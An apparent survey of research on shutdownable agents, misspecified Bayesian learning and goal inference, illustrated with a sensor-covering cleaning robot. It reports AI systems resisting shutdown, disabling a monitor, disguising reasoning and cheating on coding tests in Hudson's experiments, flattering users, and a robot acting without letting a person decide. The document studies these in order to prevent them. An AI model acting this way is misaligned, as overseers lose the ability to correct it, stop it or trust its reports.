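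An agent that is indifferent to shutdown also has no reason to ask for it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the usual requirement that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, because it may be desirable for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. An agent that plans as though shutdown is impossible won't sacrifice anything to encourage it.

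The agent may also start work that is dangerous to interrupt. Suppose one job is worth 10 if the agent finishes it and −100 if a shutdown interrupts it, while another is worth 9 either way. If the real chance of a shutdown is 20 per cent, the first job is worth −12 on average, but the agent chooses it because it plans as if no shutdown will happen.

An agent with no interest in shutdown can still do damage. Holtman's paperclip maker is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it may take the terminal apart for spare parts or scrap metal. He suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and giving the agent a cheaper supply of materials nearby. This works only if the learned model represents both facts accurately. More generally, an error in that model can make an action look harmless in the planning world when it would damage a safety device in the real one. No known technique eliminates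 this risk, so Holtman recommends several independent safety mechanisms.

People are a particular difficulty because the planning world puts models of them in a situation that real people don't face. In Holtman's earlier simulations, the people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal didn't work. The agent may then prepare for a conflict that real people, whose terminal works, have no reason to start. Holtman warns that making the people in the planning world stronger could make the real agent more dangerous, even though it might seem likely to discourage the agent from fighting them. People's reactions can also give an agent indirect reasons to control a stop button that it has no direct reason to care about.

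### Recent designs

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes a milder kind of false belief. He would train agents to have preferences between possible "lives" of the same length but not between lives of different lengths. He proves that, given some further conditions, such an agent acts as though it is certain that it can't affect the probability of shutdown at each moment, although it can still expect to be shut down.

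In his example, an agent that wants paperclips can allow a shutdown or resist it. If it resists, it loses one paperclip but is more likely to run for longer.

| Option | Paperclips in a short life | Paperclips in a long life | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares lives of the same length, finds that allowing shutdown is better at both lengths, and allows it. The argument depends on resistance having some downside for the agent.

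Thornley keeps the agent's probabilities accurate because an agent that gave some length of life zero probability would never revise that belief. It might also accept a bet that loses everything if its life has that length and wins nothing otherwise. Thornley's agent would refuse the bet because accepting is worse for one length and no better for any other. An agent with effective disbelief in that length would have no reason to refuse. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies a training method for agents like Thornley's to reinforcement learning and language models. The method lowers the reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, so that the agent learns to choose between lengths at random.

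Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed. His alternative first lets the agent refuse any update, including a shutdown, at no cost. Let W(a) be the total reward the agent predicts under its original goal if it takes action a and refuses updates. Its new reward is

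W(a) if it refuses updates, and W(a) + δ if it accepts them

where δ is a small bonus. The agent cares only about this immediate reward. Since refusing is free, a costly action to prevent an update lowers W(a), and the bonus then makes accepting better than refusing. Like the earlier designs, this one scores actions by a future in which the update doesn't happen, but the agent itself can predict accurately that it will.

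Hudson proves that this does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update, given that an agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. He also extends the method to agents that build other agents, but the designer must then be able to identify which actions would create agents that resist updates.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward function can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for an off switch across a class of problems that includes opportunities to tamper with rewards. The proof concerns agents that add up rewards over time, so it does not apply to Hudson's agent, which considers only the reward for its present action.

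Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their prompts. Hudson gave the models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and told them that a monitor would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When also told that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time under the original goal and 1 per cent under the transformed one. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They still cheated 92 per cent of the time, because the transformation keeps the original goal of passing the tests.

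## Bayesian learning when the true model is missing

The designers of shutdown-indifferent agents choose which false assumption an agent will plan with, but in most systems nobody chooses the errors or knows where they are. Every hypothesis the agent considers leaves something out, so its model is misspecified, meaning that none of its hypotheses matches the process that produces the data. This can be true of P, of Q or of both. Bayes' rule still produces probabilities that add up to 1, but they can't measure how likely each hypothesis is to be true, because every hypothesis is false.

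### Which wrong hypothesis wins

KL divergence measures how far a hypothesis is from the truth. If T is the true distribution of an observation y, and M is its distribution under some hypothesis, then

D(T‖M) = Σ_y T(y) · log [T(y) / M(y)]

This is T's average advantage over M per observation, in log probability. It is 0 if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from the truth.

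Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.4 or that it is 0.7, and starts with even odds. The divergences are

0.5 · log(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.6) ≈ 0.020 for 0.4

0.5 · log(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.3) ≈ 0.087 for 0.7

Each toss therefore adds an average of 0.067 to the log odds in favour of 0.4, even though the coin is fair. The odds are about 800 to 1 after 100 tosses with 50 heads, and about 10²⁹ to 1 after 1,000 tosses with 500 heads.

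The agent can also become almost certain of 0.7 instead. Replacing one tail with a head multiplies the odds for 0.7 by 3.5, so 60 heads in 100 tosses would give odds of about 350 to 1 for 0.7. A fair coin gives at least 60 heads in about 3 per cent of runs of 100 tosses. Two agents with the same prior and fair coins can therefore become almost certain of different false models.

More tosses normally fix this second problem, because the evidence increasingly favors the better hypothesis, but they don't if the hypotheses are equally good. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, work through a case from Berk in which the coin is fair and the agent's two hypotheses put the probability of heads at 0.25 and 0.75. Each head triples the odds for 0.75, and each tail triples the odds for 0.25. After 100 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about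 10, which gives odds of about 59,000 to 1 for one of the hypotheses. The agent's belief keeps swinging forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

A model with a continuous range of hypotheses can be overconfident too. Suppose an agent estimates an average from noisy readings and assumes a noise variance of 1 when it is really 4. Its 95 per cent intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain the true average only about 67 per cent of the time. Collecting more readings shrinks the intervals and the errors at the same rate, so that percentage never improves. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2026) describes this as a general problem in which the posterior still centres on the best-fitting hypothesis, but its spread no longer matches the spread of the estimates.

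### A better fit can lead to worse decisions

KL divergence ranks hypotheses by how well they predict the data, which may not be what matters for a decision. Suppose somebody offers the agent bets on the fair coin that win 1.2 or lose 1.

| Bet | True expected value | Value if heads has probability 0.4 | Value if heads has probability 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On heads | 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.54 |
| On tails | 0.1 | 0.32 | −0.34 |

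If the only bets on offer are on heads, an agent that has learned a 0.4 probability of heads refuses them all. An agent that believed the probability was 0.7 would be further from the truth but would gain 0.1 per toss. Massari and Newton (2020) point out in *Learning and equilibrium in misspecified models* that Bayes' rule may not converge to the hypothesis whose actions have the highest payoff, so agents with other learning rules could displace a population of Bayesians.

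The same applies to a goal model. If covered sensors are rare in the data, a Q that predicts thousands of ordinary sensor readings slightly better will receive more posterior weight than one that is right about covered sensors. The planner may then cause sensors to be covered often.

### When actions determine the data

The coin lands the same way whatever the agent believes. Most agents affect what they observe, so a belief leads to an action, the action produces data, and the data change the belief. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the points at which this loop can come to rest. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the agent takes action a, and let θ label its hypotheses. The fit of a hypothesis is its divergence from the truth, weighted by how often the agent takes each action:

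K(σ, θ) = Σₐ σ(a) · D(T(·|a) ‖ M_θ(·|a))

A pattern of behaviour σ is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a belief such that

1. every action the agent takes is optimal under that belief, and
2. the belief gives weight only to hypotheses that minimise K(σ, θ).

An action with σ(a) = 0 drops out of the sum, so only the agent's model limits its beliefs about untried actions. Esponda and Pouzo prove that every problem with finitely many actions and outcomes has at least one equilibrium, and that if behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium.

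Their main example is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one. The monopolist doesn't know this and assumes that sales equal α − β · price, with α between 33 and 40 and β between 3 and 3.5. Only α = 42 and β = 4 would fit average sales at both prices, and both values are outside the assumed ranges.

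| What the monopolist charges | Best-fitting α and β | Predicted revenue at 2 | Predicted revenue at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 40 and 3 | 68 | 100 |
| Always 10 | From 33 and 3.1 to 37 and 3.5 | 53.6 to 60 | 20 |
| 10 in one period out of 36 | 40 and 3.33 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

Charging either price, 2 or 10, produces data that make the other look better. Neither price is an equilibrium alone, so the price never settles. *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles* (Nyarko, 1991) found the same for a monopolist of this kind. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) shows that the frequency of past actions is key to predicting what such an agent will do. Here that frequency does settle, at one high price in every 36 periods. The cycle lowers average revenue only slightly, from 68 to about 66.7.

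### Learning that makes things worse

An agent can also settle permanently on a bad action. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo's 2026 chapter, a worker overestimates their own ability, and their average output is (ability + effort) × θ, where θ is an unknown rate of return. Suppose the worker's ability is 1 but they are certain it is 2, the true θ is 1, and effort e costs e²/2. The best effort equals θ, so the worker should choose 1.

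Suppose the worker starts with the correct belief about θ and chooses an effort of 1. Output averages 2, but the worker, who believes their ability is 2, expected 3. The worker therefore concludes that θ is 2/3 and reduces effort to 2/3. Output then averages 1.67, below the 1.78 that the worker now expects, so the estimate falls to 0.625. Effort and the estimate both settle at about 0.618. Average output there is 1.618, exactly as the worker expects, so the data no longer contradict the worker's beliefs, although output at a different effort would. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove that beliefs and actions converge in a class of problems like this, in which a single number can summarise what the agent believes.

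A small error in an agent's model can lead it to a false belief. In another example from the chapter, an agent is learning whether its ability is low (0.3) or high (0.6). It succeeds with probability ability × effort + base rate, and it assumes a base rate of 0.20 when the true rate is 0.21. Effort is worthwhile only while the agent is unsure, so its effort shrinks towards zero as it becomes certain. Suppose its ability is low and it is almost sure of this, so its effort is only 0.02. The true success rate is then 0.216, while the low hypothesis predicts 0.206 and the high one predicts 0.212. The high hypothesis fits better, so the agent becomes less sure that its ability is low. When it is nearly certain that its ability is high, its effort is just as small and the evidence still favours the high hypothesis, so it keeps that belief. It would end up with the same false belief even if the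 error in the base rate were far smaller than one percentage point.

Including the truth among an agent's hypotheses doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn it. *Persistent Misperception with Correctly Specified Models, Part II* (2026) shows that when an agent must learn two quantities, the true values are an equilibrium belief, but usually one of many. Suppose output is 10 + 10 × effort, the agent has to learn both numbers, and its best effort equals its estimate of the second number. An agent that believes output is 35 + 5 × effort chooses an effort of 5, expects 60 and gets 60. It would need to vary its effort to discover the mistake, but given its beliefs, it has less and less reason to do so.

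### A goal model fitted where the planner goes

In the 100 runs that the cleaning robot's goal model is based on, the hypothesis that every "clean" reading is informative makes the same predictions as the hypothesis that only readings from an uncovered sensor are informative. Their divergences are therefore equal, and no number of additional cleaning runs would change the odds between them.

Correcting Q with the results of the robot's actions may not stop the robot from covering its sensor. Suppose the owner inspects every room and the robot refits Q after each run. Q has only one number, q, for the probability that a room is clean after a "clean" reading, regardless of how the robot got that reading. The probability after any other reading stays at 0.05. P still predicts the readings correctly, so covering the sensor scores q and cleaning scores 0.8q + 0.01. Covering scores higher as long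 as q is above 0.05.

The robot starts with q at 0.95 and covers its sensor. The owner finds dirty rooms, so q falls. If q fell below 0.05, the robot would clean, and the clean rooms would push q back up. In the only Berk–Nash equilibrium, the robot covers its sensor in about 94 per cent of runs and only 5 per cent of rooms are clean, even though the robot gets an accurate inspection of every room. Q is then calibrated on average, because 5 per cent of "clean" readings come from clean rooms.

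The inspections fail because Q cannot represent the difference between the two actions. If Q also took the action as an input, a few inspections would show that covering is worth 0 and cleaning 0.77, and the robot would clean. But a more flexible goal model can keep underrating an action, because the planner avoids that action and so never produces the results that would correct Q. When Q overrates an action, the planner takes it, and the results can correct the error. Developers who retrain a reward model on a language model's latest answers face the same problem.

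In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory directly to language models, using an extension called Berk–Nash rationalizability, which covers behaviour that never settles. The method starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes any that no belief learned from the remaining actions could justify. Every action that a learning agent keeps returning to survives this process, and for the monopolist both prices survive. Xu and colleagues derive conditions under which flattering the user becomes either a stable habit or one half of a cycle, because the model can't distinguish approval from accuracy. They report that experiments on six families of models match these predictions, and conclude that developers should change what a model can believe instead of adjusting its rewards.

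The experiments show that behaviour switches between patterns as rewards change, but they are weaker evidence of the cause. The theorem assumes an agent that learns like a Bayesian and chooses optimally given its beliefs, and other learning processes might produce the same patterns.

### Giving the data less weight

*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) presents a simple problem in which Bayesian learning fails to find the best hypothesis available, although Berk's theorem might suggest that it can be relied on to do so.

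They generated each data point by tossing a fair coin. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was random noise around 0. On tails, both were exactly 0. The hypotheses were polynomial curves of degree up to 50, each with the same amount of noise at every x. A flat line at zero was the best hypothesis by every measure they considered. It had the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution, gave the best predictions of y and correctly estimated its own average error. The prior gave it substantial weight, but after 100 data points the Bayesian estimate was a wavy curve that predicted badly. In similar experiments with many independent inputs in place of powers of x, the posterior moved to more complex hypotheses as the data increased.

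The points at zero cause trouble even though they lie exactly on the correct line, because they have no noise and every hypothesis has equal noise everywhere. A mixture of hypotheses can match such data better than any single curve. Averaging many wavy curves that agree at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere gives a confident prediction at 0 and a vague one everywhere else. The mixture does well under Bayes' rule because its probabilities are good, even though the curves in it are poor guides to the average value of y. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise equal everywhere, standard Bayesian learning did very well.

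This problem does not contradict Berk's result, because it violates conditions that the result requires. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extends the result to models with infinitely many parameters, under further conditions. In a version of the problem with a large but fixed number of parameters, Grünwald and van Ommen found that Bayesian learning did recover, but only with vastly more data than a correct model would need. They demonstrated the failure by simulation and note that it is not yet known how often real data behave this way.

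Their remedy is to reduce the influence of the data. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) · likelihood(data | θ)^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns. In the polynomial problem, a rate of about 0.4 gave good predictions. For the coin with hypotheses 0.4 and 0.7, the same rate would give odds of about 14 to 1 after 100 typical tosses, instead of about 800 to 1. But the odds would still grow without limit as the tosses continued, so tempering only delays false certainty when the true model is missing.

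Choosing η is difficult because the ordinary Bayesian method of choosing it tends to pick a value close to 1. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order and predicts each point from the earlier ones. It scores each prediction as if the agent had drawn one hypothesis at random from its tempered posterior, and picks the η with the lowest total loss:

Σᵢ E_θ [−log M_θ(yᵢ)]

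The Bayesian method averages over hypotheses before taking the logarithm, so a mixture of disagreeing curves can score well. SafeBayes averages afterwards, so a value of η scores worse when the curves disagree. In experiments, SafeBayes did far better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when the model was right.

*When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) examines another way to choose the learning rate η, by comparing the data with what the fitted model would produce. In a standard linear model with known noise, this check gives the same result for every η, so it can't help choose one. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* reports that a single η cannot in general correct the uncertainty about every parameter.

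### Stopping a doubtful module from altering a trusted one

Tempering treats all the data alike, but a statistician often knows which part of a model is suspect. Suppose an accurate instrument measures the dirt in a room at 10 units, with a standard error of 1, and a cheap sensor there reads 13. The sensor has an unknown bias, which the model assumes is around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Full Bayesian inference combines the two readings and gives an estimate of 12.4 units of dirt and a sensor bias of 0.6. If the sensor really reads 3 units too high, the room contains 10 units, and the wrong assumption about the bias has made the estimate 2.4 units too high.

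Cut inference prevents this. Let φ be the quantity that the trusted module measures, using data Z, and let ζ be the quantity that belongs to the doubtful module, which has data Y. *Bayesian inference for misspecified generative models* (2023) sets out the difference. The full posterior for φ is proportional to p(φ | Z) · p(Y | φ), and the second factor is the "feedback" through which the doubtful module affects φ. Cut inference deletes that factor and keeps the rest:

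p_cut(φ, ζ) = p(φ | Z) · p(ζ | φ, Y)

The dirt estimate stays at 10, and the bias estimate becomes 3. Uncertainty still passes from the trusted module to the doubtful one, so the bias estimate has a standard error of 1.

Cutting loses the information in the deleted factor. If the assumption about the sensor had been right, full inference would have reduced the variance of the dirt estimate from 1 to 0.2, whereas cutting leaves it at 1. *Posterior risk of modular and semi-modular Bayesian inference* (2023) proves that cutting is more accurate when the doubtful module is grossly wrong, but finds that this result is of little use when the error is mild. Semi-modular inference is a compromise between the two methods, controlled by a setting γ, where 1 gives the full posterior and 0 gives the cut. *Optimization-centric cutting feedback for semiparametric models* (2025) reports that such partial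 cuts are optimal when misspecification is mild.

Cut inference deliberately uses inconsistent models, so a statistician who bets on their estimates can be made to lose money. Suppose a contract pays 1 for each unit of dirt. Before the sensor reports, the full model values the contract at 12.4 conditional on a reading of 13. After that reading, the cut estimate values it at 10. A trader could sell the contract to the statistician at 12.4, conditional on that reading, and then buy it back at 10. The statistician can avoid the loss by refusing to bet on the full model's predictions, which is reasonable for somebody who already distrusts that model. Many practitioners accept this weakness. For example, researchers who model drugs often estimate how a drug's concentration changes in the body without letting data on its effects alter that estimate, as *Asymptotics of cut distributions and robust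 modular inference using Posterior Bootstrap* (2021) describes.

A cut is useful for an agent with separate models because it blocks influence in only one direction. A designer can stop doubtful evidence about goals from changing P while still passing P's conclusions to Q. The cleaning robot's design blocks both directions, so P's knowledge of the cloth never reaches Q.

### Acting on the fear that every model is wrong

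Agents in a Berk–Nash equilibrium never consider that their own models might be wrong. Only the outside analyst does, as *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) observes. An agent that does consider this possibility can change how it makes decisions instead of how it learns.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent proposed a rule in which the agent imagines an opponent who distorts its model M into some other distribution N, and pays for the distortion in KL divergence:

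V(a) = min_N { E_N[u | a] + λ · D(N‖M) }

A small λ puts only a small penalty on distortions, which makes the agent cautious. A very large λ brings back ordinary expected utility. The minimum is −λ · log E_M[exp(−u/λ) | a]. Suppose M is the correct model of the fair coin, and the agent is offered the bet on heads that wins 1.2 or loses 1, which has an expected value of 0.1. With λ = 10, the agent values the bet at 0.04 and accepts. With λ = 1, the opponent reduces the chance of heads to 0.1, and the agent values the bet at −0.41. The agent rejects the bet whenever λ is below about 6, giving up an average of 0.1 per toss to guard against an error that M doesn't have.

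Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, extend the rule to an agent with a set S of models, none of which it fully trusts. The opponent pays only for the distance to the nearest model in the set:

V(a) = min_N { E_N[u | a] + λ · min_{M∈S} D(N‖M) }

If the set contains the hypotheses that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 and with probability 0.7, the agent refuses the bet on heads because of the first and the bet on tails because of the second. It refuses both bets even when λ is very large, although both are worth taking.

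This kind of caution doesn't help the cleaning robot if Q remains its only account of what a reading means. With λ = 1, the value of covering the sensor falls from 0.95 to 0.92, and the value of cleaning falls from 0.77 to 0.67. Covering has the higher value at every λ, because the rule applies the same penalty for doubting any reading, regardless of where Q is likely to fail. The second rule would work if the designer thought of a model in which covering leaves the room dirty and added it to the set. Covering would then be worth 0, and the robot would clean.

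Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, try to avoid this by giving the agent an enormous set of models, such as every environment that a computer could simulate within certain limits of time and memory. At each step, the agent ranks the models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

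π = argmax_π min_{M∈S_β} V_M(π)

Here S_β is the set of models the agent keeps, and V_M(π) is the expected future reward of policy π under model M. The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, who may be a person. It does so when its worst-case value is 0, or with some probability when the mentor seems likely to do better.

Take any event E that has never happened, such as covering the sensor. The set includes a model that matches the true environment until E happens and predicts zero reward forever afterwards. As long as E hasn't happened, this model predicts everything as well as the truth does, so no evidence can lower its odds against the truth. If β is high enough, the agent keeps the model, any policy that leads to E has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor. Ignorance about untried actions, which allowed Q to go on overrating a covered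 sensor, now discourages the agent from trying one. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will never be the first to cause E with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / w_E

where w_E is the prior probability of that gloomy model. The designer doesn't have to describe E or recognise it as bad.

The required pessimism can be extreme. If w_E is one in a million, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999, so the agent has to consider almost every model that it hasn't ruled out. Computing the worst case over such a set is intractable. The proof covers failures that a designer cannot foresee, but it assumes that the true environment is among the models.

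Cohen and Hutter show that in the long run the agent earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. If the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 1/2, the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time. But the guarantee against causing unprecedented events applies to good events as well as bad ones. A sufficiently pessimistic cleaning robot probably won't try a better way of cleaning, or put a cloth over the sensor, until its mentor has done the same.

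## Inferring goals from a wrong model of a person

A robot that only repeats what its mentor has done can't do better than the mentor. If it could work out what the mentor wants, it could pursue the same goal in ways the mentor never tried. Methods that infer goals from behaviour are called inverse reinforcement learning. The designer assumes a rule for how goals lead to choices, and the robot inverts the rule to find the goals that best explain the choices it has seen. The rule, including any mistake about how people choose or what they know, becomes part of the goal model Q.

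### From choices to goals

One widely used rule treats people as noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational. They usually pick the better action, and they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. Let v(a; u) be the value of action a to a person whose goal is u. (Most papers write Q for this quantity.) The person takes action a with probability

Pr(a | u) = exp(β · v(a; u)) / Σ_b exp(β · v(b; u))

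where the sum runs over all the available actions b. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person almost always picks the best action. Bayes' rule then gives Q(u | a) ∝ Q(u) · Pr(a | u).

Suppose the cleaning robot sees its owner choose bleach over soap. The robot's prior probability is 0.8 that the owner wants a hygienic room and 0.2 that the owner just likes the smell of bleach. The robot knows that soap cleans this floor better. If the owner knows it too, soap is worth 1 and bleach 0 under the hygiene goal, and the reverse under the smell goal. The odds for hygiene start at 4 to 1, and one choice of bleach then multiplies them by exp(−β).

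| What the robot assumes about the owner | Probability of the hygiene goal after one choice of bleach | What the robot buys |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that soap cleans better, β = 0.5 | 0.71 | Soap |
| Knows that soap cleans better, β = 2 | 0.35 | Bleach |
| Thinks that bleach cleans better, β = 2 | 0.80 | Soap |

With enough data, a robot with the wrong β still finds the right goal, but a robot that is wrong about the owner's beliefs can become more confident in the wrong one. Suppose the owner wants hygiene. An owner who knows about soap will choose it more often than not, and each such choice multiplies the odds for hygiene by exp(β), so a wrong β only makes the robot learn too fast or too slowly. But an owner with β = 2 who thinks bleach cleans better will choose bleach about nine times in ten. If the robot assumes that this owner knows soap cleans better, ten choices leave odds of about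 2 million to 1 against hygiene. Berk's theorem predicts this kind of error, since the smell goal fits the data better than the only version of the hygiene goal the robot considers.

A robot that correctly models the owner's false belief avoids this error, but it can't learn the owner's goal from the choices, because both goals make choosing bleach equally likely. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) is the usual source for the general problem, which is that, without further assumptions, a learner can't work out both what people value and how their values lead to choices. In the formula above, for example, reversing the sign of β and of every value leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so someone who reliably gets what they want behaves exactly like someone with the opposite goal who reliably picks the worst option.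 Other evidence can sometimes help. If someone tells the owner that soap cleans better, an owner who wants hygiene will switch, but one who likes the smell of bleach won't.

### How far an error in the model spreads

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a learner that is wrong about how a person chooses actions will still, given unlimited data, infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one. If the learner assumes that people always act optimally, this is not guaranteed when the assumption is wrong in any way. If it assumes the Boltzmann rule, the person can follow any rule that gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. The owner who wrongly believes in bleach does not meet this condition, because they take the action that best serves their goal less often than the alternative.

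A stricter standard requires the inferred reward function to rank all policies correctly, including the bad ones. Inference that assumes the Boltzmann rule can meet this standard if β is wrong, but not if the rule is wrong in any other way. A third common rule assumes that people maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour. With that rule, only the weight on the bonus can be wrong.

None of the three rules is robust to a wrong model of what actions lead to, or to a wrong discount rate, the factor that multiplies a reward's value to the person for each step of delay. Suppose a person can walk one step to a snack worth 1 or three steps to a meal worth 2. With a discount rate of 0.5, the snack is worth 0.5 from where they stand and the meal is worth 0.25, so they usually take the snack. A robot that knows β and the value of the snack, but assumes a discount rate of 0.9, must infer that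 the meal is worth about 0.89 to explain the same choices. If the robot can later bring either one in a single step, it will bring the snack, although the person would prefer the meal.

Skalse and Abate were surprised by how much the discount rate matters, since researchers often choose it somewhat arbitrarily. But under their test, the best policies must be exactly the same. They presume that a nearly correct discount rate would give similar policies, but leave that question open.

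Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, compare the error in the inferred goal, measured as the squared distance between the true reward parameters θ and the inferred ones θ̂, with the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and the assumed model. In their worst case, actions vary continuously, and for any dataset and any assumed model there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every state but whose true goal is very far from the inferred one. They construct such a person by adding a spike of probability at exactly the recorded actions, and only under certain goals. The spike is so narrow that it hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, but it makes the recorded actions overwhelming evidence for a goal that is unlikely under the assumed model.

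Real people are unlikely to have a quirk at exactly the actions that somebody happened to record. Hong and colleagues rule such cases out by requiring the log probability of each action to be a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Under this condition, on average over datasets,

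E[‖θ̂ − θ‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[D(person ‖ model)]

where c measures how strongly concave the function is. They also bound the divergence on the right for particular mistakes. For a wrong discount rate, the bound is proportional to the error in the rate, divided by (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂), where γ₁ and γ₂ are the true and assumed rates. If both are near 0.99, this multiplies the error by about 10,000, so the guarantee is weak for people who plan far ahead.

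The experimental results look better than the worst case. In three small grid worlds, simulated people underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or cared too little about later rewards. In the video game Lunar Lander, the learner inferred the position of the landing pad from pilots who misunderstood the physics or were still learning to fly. The error in the inferred goal shrank as the model of the person improved. This also happened with a policy trained to imitate ten real players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways.

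In all of these tests the unknown goal was a single number, so an error was unlikely to go unnoticed. Hong and colleagues also measure the distance between rewards rather than the resulting harm, because some environments amplify the effects of a small disagreement about rewards.

Some errors in a model of a person matter more than others. In experiments in *Human irrationality* (2021), inference went badly wrong when the learner assumed noisy rationality but the person was short-sighted or irrational in some other systematic way. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of irrationality did much better, even with the wrong parameters. In the snack example, a robot that allowed for short-sightedness but assumed a discount rate of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would value the meal at about 1.6 and bring the right one.

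### Mistaking means for ends

Even a person with true beliefs and good judgement can mislead a learner that ignores their plans. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, in which case an assistant should cook more of them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for healthier ice cream. If she dislikes them, an assistant that reads her choice as enjoyment has mixed her beliefs about health into its model of her tastes.

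Marklund and colleagues use a three-state environment to show how harmful this can be. In the common state the agent receives a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability ε. A successful attempt takes it to a stepping stone, where it receives −1 per step and can either stay or move on to the goal. The goal gives a reward of M and sends the agent back to the common state.

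With ε = 0.01 and M = 20, a full cycle lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Staying on the stepping stone earns −1 per step, the worst result possible. Suppose the learned reward function is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 0.2 instead of −1. Staying there then scores 0.2 per step and the cycle scores about 0.198, so the agent stays on the stepping stone forever.

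The usual method of learning rewards makes this kind of error likely. People compare short clips of behaviour, and the learner assumes that they prefer the clip with more reward. But people also care about where a clip leaves the agent. Marklund and colleagues model this by adding the future value of the last state to the rewards in the clip. If each comparison is between two single moves from the same state, and the data are unlimited, the learned reward of every state equals its future value plus a constant. In the example, the stepping stone is worth 18.6 more than the common state, and the goal only 1.2 more than the stepping stone. A learner that treats these values as rewards therefore rewards the stepping stone almost as highly as the goal, and the agent can stay there indefinitely.

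Something similar happened in practice to an agent trained with a learned reward function on the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it climbed to the top rung and stayed there. A video of the run shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs, which fits this explanation, although the run was not a controlled test of it.

The theorems cover only the three-state environment, and in practice a learned reward function is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and future value. Marklund and colleagues expect problems when the agent can't return often to the states with the highest reward but can linger in valuable states that give little reward. Rewarding progress is not always harmful, though. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell showed how to reward an agent for moving to a more valuable state and penalize it for moving back, without changing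 the ranking of policies. These rewards and penalties cancel over a loop, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a step or standing still.

### Robots that decide when to obey

A person who sees an agent stuck on a ladder could tell it to move on. If the agent infers its goals, whether it obeys depends on what it thinks the order means. Researchers study this with assistance games, in which a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows, and the robot learns about it from the person's actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that the robot's conclusions depend on the whole policy it assumes the person is following, not only on the action it sees.

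In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose the robot thinks the plan is worth 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting has an expected value of 0.2, while waiting for a person who always decides correctly has an expected value of 0.6, so the robot waits. But if it thinks the plan is good with probability 0.95 and that the person decides wrongly one time in ten, the expected values are 0.9 for acting and 0.85 for waiting, so the robot acts without letting the person decide.

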